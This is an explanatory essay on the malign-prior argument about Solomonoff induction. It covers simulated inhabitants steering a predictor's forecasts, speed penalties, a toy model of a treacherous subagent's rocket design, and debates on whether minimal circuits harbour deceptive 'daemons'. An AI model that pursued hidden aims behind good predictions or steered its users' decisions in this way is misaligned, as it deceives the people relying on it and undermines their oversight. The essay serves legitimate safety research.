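Kosoy regards steering as a disagreement between the predictor, which concludes that it is in a simulation, and its users, who have the same evidence but do not conclude this. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, but ordinary predictors effectively have different priors because each one's hypotheses start from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectures that a similar theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe, which would rule out this kind of disagreement.

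Nobody had proved the conjecture when Kosoy gave the interview. Even if it is true, it guarantees only that the Oracle and its users will agree, not that their beliefs will be accurate. In Matolcsi's story, where most Oracles that face great decisions really are in simulations, the users might come to share the Oracle's belief. The theory also requires an agent with finite source code, which AIXI lacks because no program computes it. Kosoy adds that some agents might discover physicalism without help, for example if they had a computer that could run a short version of their own code.

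A participant in a discussion of related work on acausal attacks compares preventing steering to cryptography. Some cryptographic protocols are proven to resist every possible attack, given certain assumptions, even though nobody could list all the attacks. A similar theorem about a predictor would cover inhabitants of the modeled world who are more ingenious than any that people have imagined.

### Penalising computation

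Unlike M, a speed prior penalises computation as well as length. Suppose each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. A program that takes 2^400 steps to run a universe then has a time penalty of 400 bits, while a rough model of the person in the sealed room that takes 2^60 steps has a penalty of 60. The model of the person has more weight as long as it is less than 340 bits longer than the program for the universe. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the penalty favours a local model over one that includes distant aliens.

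Taylor does not expect this to work, because a program can take the aliens into account without simulating them. It could contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, and use them to estimate the probability that Earth is in a zoo. Such a program might be both short and fast.

One commenter asks how a program that reasons abstractly about the aliens could know which bits they would choose without simulating them, and why it would ever get more weight than a program for an Earth that nobody interferes with. The commenter's suggested answer to the second question is that many possible zoos might each have about as much weight as the real Earth. The first question is harder, because the program might infer that the aliens want the users to build a certain machine but would still have to guess which forecast would bring this about. So abstract reasoning may get past the penalty,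 but it would probably steer less precisely than a full simulation.

Christiano pointed out to Taylor that a neural network without weight sharing is probably safe. Weight sharing means using the same parameters at many points in a computation. Without it, training has to set separate parameters for every step, so each extra step makes the network harder to find. A speed penalty would need to guarantee that the accurate predictor that uses the least computation contains no reasoning about how to influence its users. Taylor built a toy model of when such reasoning gives an outside agent influence.

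### The rocket that A cannot design alone

Agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate another agent, B, and use B's design. B also wants a successful rocket, but would prefer one that secretly serves B's own aims, for example by carrying robots loyal to B.

A design is a string of bits, r. Its success s(r) and its treachery t(r) are numbers between 0 and 1. The two agents have these utilities:

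- A: s(r) − 0.1·t(r)
- B: s(r) + 0.1·t(r)

Success depends on a hash function h, which turns any string into another string that looks random. Computing h(r) is quick, but the only practical way to find an r whose hash has some unusual property is to try one string after another. In the model, s(r) is 1 if h(r) begins with 100 zeros, and 0 otherwise. The treachery t(r) is the first bit of r.

B knows two successful designs. The first, r₀, begins with 0, so it is harmless, while r₁ begins with 1 and is treacherous. A knows neither, and to find a successful design by itself it would have to try about 2^100 strings, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion strings per second.

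| Design A builds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A's own guess, beginning with 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| r₀ | 1 | 1 |
| r₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Both agents use causal decision theory. A simulates B and reads B's message, and B expects A to build any design that works, because even a treacherous one is worth 0.9 to A. B therefore sends r₁. A computes h(r₁), finds the 100 zeros, sees from the first bit that the design is treacherous, and builds it anyway.

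If A knew both r₀ and r₁, it would build r₀ and ignore B. More generally, B computes its message from what it knows. If A knows all of that too, the message gives A no new information about which design is best, and B's preferences cannot affect A's choice.

Taylor finds it odd that an idealised A would lack this knowledge, since A simulates B, and any search the simulated B ran to find its designs took place inside A's own computation. She suggests it might be possible to design a reasoner that learns every logical fact computed anywhere within it. A logical inductor does not fully do this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines them over time. It contains programs called traders, which can compute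 a result before the inductor learns it. The inductor can then learn the result only from their trades, as A learns a design only from B's message.

A might also be unable to extract B's knowledge in a reasonable time. Suppose an exact method takes 2^n steps, while a shortcut that A does not fully understand takes n² steps and has a small, unknown bias. For n = 100, the exact method takes about 10^30 steps and the shortcut takes 10,000. A has good evidence that the shortcut works, but finding out why could take nearly as long as running the exact method.

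Taylor later concluded that learning from one's subagents probably does not solve the problem in every case. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she expects even highly efficient agents to spend resources on preventing their own parts from taking over. This could take a lot of resources if every part has parts of its own. If each of ten levels adds 10 per cent to the total, the agent needs about 2.6 times as many. One person who replied to her essay doubts that well-constructed minds develop parts that try to take over, because the human visual system, for example, does not seem to.

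### Whether the smallest circuit can have aims of its own

In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano considers the simplest case of a computation penalty. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. He calls an agent inside a predictor a daemon if it predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own aims. He asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task, such as predicting someone's behaviour to a given accuracy, can be a daemon.

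Christiano suspects the smallest circuit that predicts well cannot contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could replace this reasoning with the answer "yes", and it would never decide to stop predicting well. The argument resembles the rocket model, because the knowledge that makes the daemon useful is already inside it. Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every way of extracting that knowledge, including ways that nobody could find in practice.

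The natural proof would give a procedure for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same task. But someone could use cryptography to scramble the daemon's circuit so that no efficient procedure can separate its useful knowledge from its aims. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to establish that it exists without showing how to find it.

One proposed counterexample starts with a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit has to represent the opponent, so it already contains an adversary. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, it can play the training games in a way that invites a particular response, then exploit that response in the later ones. Even the smallest circuit that predicts the training games would include this plan. But the task requires a model of a hostile agent, so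 the example doesn't show that a daemon would appear in a task that doesn't require one.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the smallest circuit that solves a task can be deceptive, under two assumptions. The first is that the smallest circuit for a large collection of tasks uses machine learning, meaning that it searches for a policy for each task and then follows it. The second is that this search finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. Hubinger combines the collection into a single task, which selects one of the original tasks at random at the start and never switches to another. The circuit has to achieve the same average performance on the combined task as on the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and it behaves deceptively on the combined task too.

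The penalty applies to the circuit that searches for policies, not to the policies it finds. A small search circuit may well favor simple policies, and Hubinger argues that the simplest policies for a difficult task are likely to be deceptive.

With only a few tasks, a table of ready-made answers would be smaller than a circuit that learns, but the table grows with every new task. If a learning circuit needs a million gates and each table entry needs a thousand, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than a thousand tasks.

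One critic points out that the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to deception and would work equally well for any other property that a circuit might have on at least one task. It shows that an open question about a collection of tasks is equivalent to one about a single task, so the case for deception depends on whether the assumptions about learning are plausible. Another critic doubts them, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good program directly, and that the smallest circuit might contain the right shortcuts from the start. Hubinger replies that no table could cover a large enough set of problems, such as finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, and that a general search method is probably hard to beat for such a set.

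A later commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but asked whether the search for small circuits caused the deception or only failed to prevent it. If that search is safe in itself, people could also reward the predictor for using it internally. Suppose the predictor trains a second model and relies on its forecast. An evaluator who knows why small circuits are safer would trust the forecast more if the predictor had used that search to find the second model. Nobody knows whether this works when models train further models in turn.

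Christiano values the question mainly because it resembles more important ones. Nearly all practical learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example through weight sharing, so even a proof that the smallest circuits are safe would not apply to them directly.

### Refusing to be influenced

In the rocket model, A accepts the treacherous design because A would lose 0.9 by rejecting it. But A could commit in advance to build only designs that begin with 0. If B predicts this, its best choice is to send r₀, since a working rocket is worth 1 to B and a failed one is worth almost nothing. A then gets a harmless rocket. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* recommends the same policy towards simulators.

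The commitment works in the rocket model because A knows that the design came from B and can check its first bit. A must also commit before B does. If B had already committed to sending r₁ or nothing, A would do better to accept.

M's user has less information, because a forecast that a plan has a 97 per cent chance of failing looks the same whether or not it has been steered. If the user ignores all forecasts about important decisions, the predictor is no help with them. Ignoring only the steered forecasts requires a formal rule for identifying simulation hypotheses, and one participant in the wider debate changed their mind about how easy this would be after realising that nobody had such a rule. A pure predictor can't refuse on the user's behalf either. Matolcsi's Oracle, for example, only reports which observations are most likely, so it has no policy to commit to.

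Even an agent that can choose a policy relies on its beliefs to choose one. Kosoy describes a simulation in which something terrible happens unless the agent replaces its own program with one that the simulators supply. To decide whether to refuse, the agent must estimate how many simulators would have predicted its refusal and left it alone, and how many would carry out the threat anyway. Those estimates come from its prior, which may give most of its weight to hypotheses that the simulators control. This is the reason for the objection, mentioned in the previous section, that a better decision theory cannot help.

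Despite this objection, a known policy of refusal could reduce the weight of steered hypotheses before any data arrive, because whether the inhabitants try to steer a predictor depends partly on how they expect its users to respond. But the policy deters only inhabitants who can predict the refusal and care about the result. The agent must also still work out what its users want, and current proposals for doing so rely on something like M's prior. If steered hypotheses dominate that inference, the agent may refuse every threat and still pursue the wrong goals.

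## Whether the problems matter if the ideal predictor cannot be built

No computer can evaluate M, with or without the repairs in the previous section. Even if steered hypotheses dominate M, the predictors people actually use may behave differently. Whether the problems matter therefore depends on how far M is from what a computer can do, and on which arguments still hold for predictors that fall short of it.

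### Degrees of uncomputability

Mathematicians classify uncomputable things by how much help a computer would need to calculate them. A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested precision and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards it. It is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it, even if they move up and down on the way. A reflective oracle can also be limit computable. Anything beyond that requires an oracle for the halting problem, or something stronger.

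Leike and Hutter (2015) place several versions of M on this scale in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. M(x) itself is lower semicomputable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits has printed x. The total never falls, but the user can't tell how much further it will rise. Suppose the total is 2^(−30) after a year, and a 10-bit program is still running. If that program then prints x, the total becomes about a million times as large.

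M's forecasts are ratios of such probabilities, so each new program the computer finds can move an estimate up or down. The forecasts are therefore only limit computable.

Rescaling M to correct for programs that stop printing keeps it limit computable, but deleting those programs may not, because it can be hard to tell which ones they are. For example, a program could print a 0 each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two. It prints forever only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and no finite run can show whether there are. Leike and Hutter use programs of this type to prove that, in some programming languages, M without the programs that stop printing is not limit computable.

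*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the analysis to agents. Even an agent that knows μ cannot always compute its best action. If two actions have the same expected reward, the agent can keep calculating more digits of both values without ever determining whether they differ. If it accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best, it can stop after finitely many digits.

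| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Actions within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows μ | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable, but not computable |
| AIXI, original definition with an unlimited future | one or two levels above limit computable | one level above limit computable |

The original definition of AIXI counts only futures in which the world never ends, which makes AIXI even harder to compute. The revised definition drops this condition. The lower bounds on how hard AIXI is to compute hold for particular programming languages. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to guide practical research, since otherwise no ordinary computer could even approximate it.

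For an informed predictor in a computable world, the main obstacle is the time the calculation takes. M's forecasts are harder to obtain, because even with unlimited time the user would never know when to stop calculating. In a random world, no calculation can produce the actual future.

### What the inhabitants can calculate

In August 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist published an objection based on this gap, in an essay listed in GreaterWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants search other worlds for people who use M to make important decisions. Nostalgebraist argues that a world where people really use M is uncomputable, so the inhabitants, who live inside a computer program, cannot simulate it. In a computable world, people can at best use a practical predictor that resembles M.

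The inhabitants can influence M, because its forecast includes whatever their program prints, but they can't calculate what M's users will do with the forecast, so they don't know which bits to write. They can study a practical predictor, but what they write may not affect its forecast. People use a practical predictor because it gives answers in time, so it has to cut off programs that run too long. Its designers would probably favour fast programs even among those it can run. A program that simulates a whole world, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, is a very slow way to predict a camera's output. Making a predictor more practical therefore gives the inhabitants more reason to expect people to use it, but also reduces the weight it gives to their world.

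One commenter replied that M is easier to access than this suggests, because anyone can sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal computer. But a forecast requires samples that match the data so far. If the shortest matching program has 400 bits, as in the earlier invented example, only about one sample in 2^400 will match.

### A world that simulates itself

Suppose the inhabitants do find a computable world whose predictor runs their program. Their simulation of that world then contains the predictor, which contains a copy of the inhabitants' own world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulation uses a tenth of the computation in the inhabitants' world, the predictor uses a thousandth of the simulation's computation, and their program uses a thousandth of the predictor's. The copy then advances one step for every ten million steps of the original, so it keeps falling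 further behind.

The inhabitants want to see where the predictor reads their world and then choose what it reads there. If it reads a bit at step 10^15 of the copy, they see this only when their own world reaches step 10^22. By then their own step 10^15 is past, and they can't change what they wrote at that step.

They could try to reason ahead of the simulation. If the predictor has read a particular channel once, they can guess that it will read that channel again. Deciding what to write there is much harder, because they would have to forecast the history of the predictor's world far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

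Nostalgebraist suspects that these difficulties reflect a general principle. If one candidate in a search can work out what the whole search will do, the search was unnecessary, because its user could have consulted that candidate alone. Steering a predictor is possible only if understanding it well enough to influence it takes much less computing power than running it.

This problem can also arise with a computable predictor. Any predictor that runs many programs up to a time limit, like the scaled-down one Soares examined, needs more steps than the worlds it considers, so the inhabitants of those worlds cannot run it either.

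### Reasoning without simulating

Defenders of Christiano's argument accept this requirement but think it is often easy to meet. One defender imagined being one of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess which signals the government will trust and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. A critic answered that the other nine can do the same, so the expert must predict their efforts too, or already be better than they are. The defender replied that this is an ordinary game in which players choose at the same time, and that people can play such games well even though they must guess what the others will do.

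Another participant described a case that requires no guessing about other minds. Several people have to find the volume of a pyramid. Each gets different measurements and knows what kind of measurements the others have. Because they are all skilled in geometry, their results depend only on their measurements, so each can work out who will find the exact volume and who can only set limits on it. Similarly, the inhabitants might work out what capable civilisations in general would do, without simulating any of them.

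The participant calls this speculative. It could plausibly help the inhabitants choose an output channel, since any civilisation would prefer channels with short descriptions. But to steer the engineers in the earlier example, the inhabitants must also know what the engineers' camera has recorded and which bit will make the engineers start the machine. The inhabitants can't infer either from general facts about capable civilisations.

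The inhabitants' task would be easier if the predictor reasoned abstractly instead of running programs. They could then simulate its reasoning, which might be fast, and the better it reasoned about M, the more closely its conclusions would follow M's, including any steering. One participant thinks this is a danger only for an AI system that blindly accepts the conclusions of a crude component that works out which world it is in, and considers the problem irrelevant to systems developed from language models. Another commenter expects the problem in most realistic designs, because an AI system has to predict a world more complex than itself and so must reason about it abstractly.

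### Whether small errors stay small

The defender with the ten experts also argued that theorists can treat the inhabitants' approximation to M as exact, because idealised models usually teach us something about real systems. Nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics, where a small number ε often measures how far a real system departs from a simpler one. In many problems, the real system behaves almost exactly like the simple one when ε is tiny, but in singular perturbation problems the two behave differently whenever ε is above zero, however small.

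For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has one solution, x = 1, when ε is zero. When ε is 0.001, it has two, close to 1 and −1,001. Making ε smaller only pushes the second solution further away. Nostalgebraist's own example is the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing. It fills almost none of the space around the wing, but a theory that leaves it out gets even the large-scale effects wrong.

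In the idealised version of Christiano's argument, the inhabitants can consult M exactly. M contains their world, which contains the same M, so the regress ends after one step. Real inhabitants would have only an approximation of M. It would contain a rougher version of their world, whose inhabitants would use a still rougher approximation, and so on. The outcome at the top level depends on every level below it. If each level adds a 1 per cent error, the errors could add up to a complete failure after about a hundred levels.

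The inhabitants also can't make the first error as small as they like, because they can't tell when their approximation is good enough. A mixture of programs that can query M is also different from M, because the programs in M can't query anything.

The defender agreed that the argument fails if the perturbation is singular, but thought it probably isn't. Chess programs face a similar regress, because each player has to reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them. One common search method models both sides' later moves as random, and it works quite well. Similar methods usually find equilibria in games where players move at the same time, and reflective oracles can represent the infinite regress exactly.

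The disagreement depends on how strongly an error at one level affects the next. The same question arose for forecasters who correct an announcement by trial and error. If each level passes on half of the error it receives, a 10 per cent error twenty levels down changes the result at the top by about one part in ten million. If each level multiplies the error by one and a half, the same error becomes far larger than the result itself. Chess programs can tolerate rough guesses about distant moves because they usually have little effect on which move is best now. Nobody has built a model of the inhabitants' situation that shows whether errors would shrink or grow.

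### Mixtures with limits on length and running time

A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* avoids uncomputability by using a finite mixture. The mixture contains every program of exactly N bits, weights them equally, and stops each one after T steps. Suppose a good predictor has a K-bit program that runs within the limit, and the computer ignores any bits after it. Then a fraction 2^(−K) of the programs in the mixture begin with that program and make its forecasts, so the good predictor has the same weight as it would in M. By the dominance argument, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the good predictor's by at most K bits.

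So the error bound does not require infinite computation, but it still requires far too much to be practical. If N is 100 and T is a billion, the mixture takes about 10^39 steps, and a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years.

A penalty on running time also lets the user work out how close an approximation is. Suppose we divide the weight of each program by the number of steps it takes to produce its output. After a million steps, all the programs still running have a combined weight of at most one millionth. But this guarantees that the forecast is close only if the data so far have a probability much greater than a millionth, and a long record usually doesn't.

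Another participant objected that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The same limit excludes other slow worlds and their inhabitants. But without the direct hypothesis, the mixture has to rely on whatever fast program predicts well. That program might itself be a method of induction, with its own prior and possibly its own aims. The error bound would not rule this out, just as it does not for M.

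The proposer replied that scientists don't simulate the universe either, and that a computable predictor that works well is enough. The objector answered that scientists judge the theory of evolution by the complexity of the theory, not by the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The objector saw no reason to trust a predictor in new situations if its hypotheses aren't meant to describe reality.

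They also disagreed about which program would be shorter. The proposer thought a method of induction that goes on to find the right predictor would almost never be shorter than the predictor itself. The objector thought it easily could be, because even a moderately complex world can need a longer description than many methods of induction do.

Christiano had described a similar mechanism in 2020. He imagined a programming language in which the user must repeat every character ten times, so a program that normally takes 100 characters takes 1,000. An interpreter for an ordinary language might take 50 characters, or 500 with the repetitions. The interpreter followed by the ordinary program then takes only 600 characters, so a predictor that uses the bad language will probably end up running programs in the ordinary language through an interpreter.

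Christiano argued that a reasoner with time to think could improve on a prior over random programs in the same way, for example by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter. If such a reasoner has a short enough description, it will outweigh the direct hypothesis. He thought neural networks might have the same weakness, because training them also amounts to using a poor prior, but he was unsure how serious this would be in practice. At the time, he favoured giving the system a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it could do better.

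### Approximations that never agree

Critics of Solomonoff's theory often object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language and that it cannot be computed. Supporters answer the first objection by pointing out that all versions of M converge as data accumulate, and the second by recommending computable approximations. One philosopher argues that these two answers are incompatible.

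Two versions of M each give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Both therefore give probability zero to the same events, and a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that their forecasts almost certainly converge. Computable approximations have no such guarantee, because Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between predictors.

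For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while another splits its weight equally between a fair coin and the hypothesis that every bit is a 1. After ten ones, the second predictor gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the bits will always be ones. The first still gives the next bit a 50 per cent chance of being a 1, and gives zero probability to an endless run of ones. More ones widen the disagreement. A 2018 theorem shows that whenever one predictor gives some probability to an event to which another gives zero probability, it must also give some probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

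Supporters could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But they would be assuming that certain computable patterns never occur, whereas M was supposed to learn all of them. They could also say that M represents their real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. The philosopher doubts that a person or machine can hold uncomputable beliefs, because anything physical can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

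This dilemma also affects the comparison between steered and direct hypotheses, because that comparison depends on description lengths, which depend on the language. Data can eventually correct a bad choice of language for M, though only after the hypotheses have made different predictions, but might never correct it for a computable approximation. One approximation might favour the steered hypothesis while another does not, so showing that one is safe would not show that the others are.

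### Problems that do not need an ideal predictor

These problems can arise without M. A contrarian device needs only a forecast it can read, and the newspaper's forecast of a bank run causes difficulties as soon as readers react to it. A practical predictor is more exposed than M in one respect, because an adversary in the same world can run a copy of it. Hostile authors of future documents need only a predictor good enough to imitate them and a user who acts on what they write.

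Steering from other worlds requires much more computation. One commenter considered an approximation to M that runs the first N programs for N steps. A program that simulates a whole world contributes nothing to this approximation until N is large enough for it to finish. If life took 10^60 steps to evolve and write its message (an invented figure), a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 10^42 seconds, more than 10^24 times the present age of the universe.

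Someone in a universe with far more computing power could run such programs, and the messages would then affect their forecasts. For everyone else, the inhabitants can steer forecasts only if a much faster program can predict what the inhabitants would write. This is consistent with Wyeth's guess that M is probably not malign in practice.

### The case for studying ideals that nobody can build

Researchers often study ideals like M deliberately. *Unbounded analysis* argues that someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what solving it would involve. Its example is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued that no machine could play chess. If he had tried to write a chess program before thinking of search trees, he would have been confused in this way. Researchers who use unbounded analysis first look for a solution that ignores the limits of real computers.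 If they dislike the solution, they state exactly what is wrong with it and add a requirement that rules out that flaw.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers helped develop reflective oracles and logical induction, works in this way. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published part of an email in which his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the method using an AI system's off switch. At first people only joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Then they recognise the open problem of making the system indifferent to whether anyone presses it. Next they solve it for a system with unlimited computing power, and much later for systems that people can build. Yudkowsky thought that most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open. He expected that the solutions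 would have very simple cores and that the complicated mathematics would not carry over to real systems.

Soares was responding to twelve reviewers who had assessed some of the institute's papers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. One reviewer expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and so avoid the paradoxes that arise when a system proves theorems about itself. Another complained that an algorithm listing all possible proofs takes exponential time.

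Soares agreed that practical systems would probably not be based on logic. He described the institute's approach as trying to design a safe system in theory, assuming a computer the size of Jupiter, and seeing which obstacles remain. He regarded even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, because the existing ideals of induction are uncomputable. He also argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work.

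This last argument applies to the contrarian device, which defeats both M and its approximations. It applies less well to steering, because a limit on running time can remove the inhabitants' worlds from the mixture. The limit may also remove the direct hypothesis, which would introduce a fault that M does not have.

Soares thought he and the funder's advisers disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make an advanced AI system safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and about how far basic research could influence which kind of system people build first.

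One commenter on the method thinks the comparison with chess is misleading. A chess game has a finite number of possible continuations, so a large enough computer could search them all. Claude Shannon also showed how a limited search could play a decent game. M requires infinite computation, and the commenter argues that a version short enough to run on any physical computer no longer does anything useful. The commenter lists several stages between having no idea how to solve a problem and solving it on real hardware, and doubts that finding a solution for an infinite computer is always the most important one.

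Another commenter compared M to a program that sorts a list by trying every possible order. A list of twenty items has more than 2 × 10^18 orders, and the program uses none of the ideas that make practical sorting fast. A third replied that writing even this program is a big step forward for someone who had not known how to sort a list at all.
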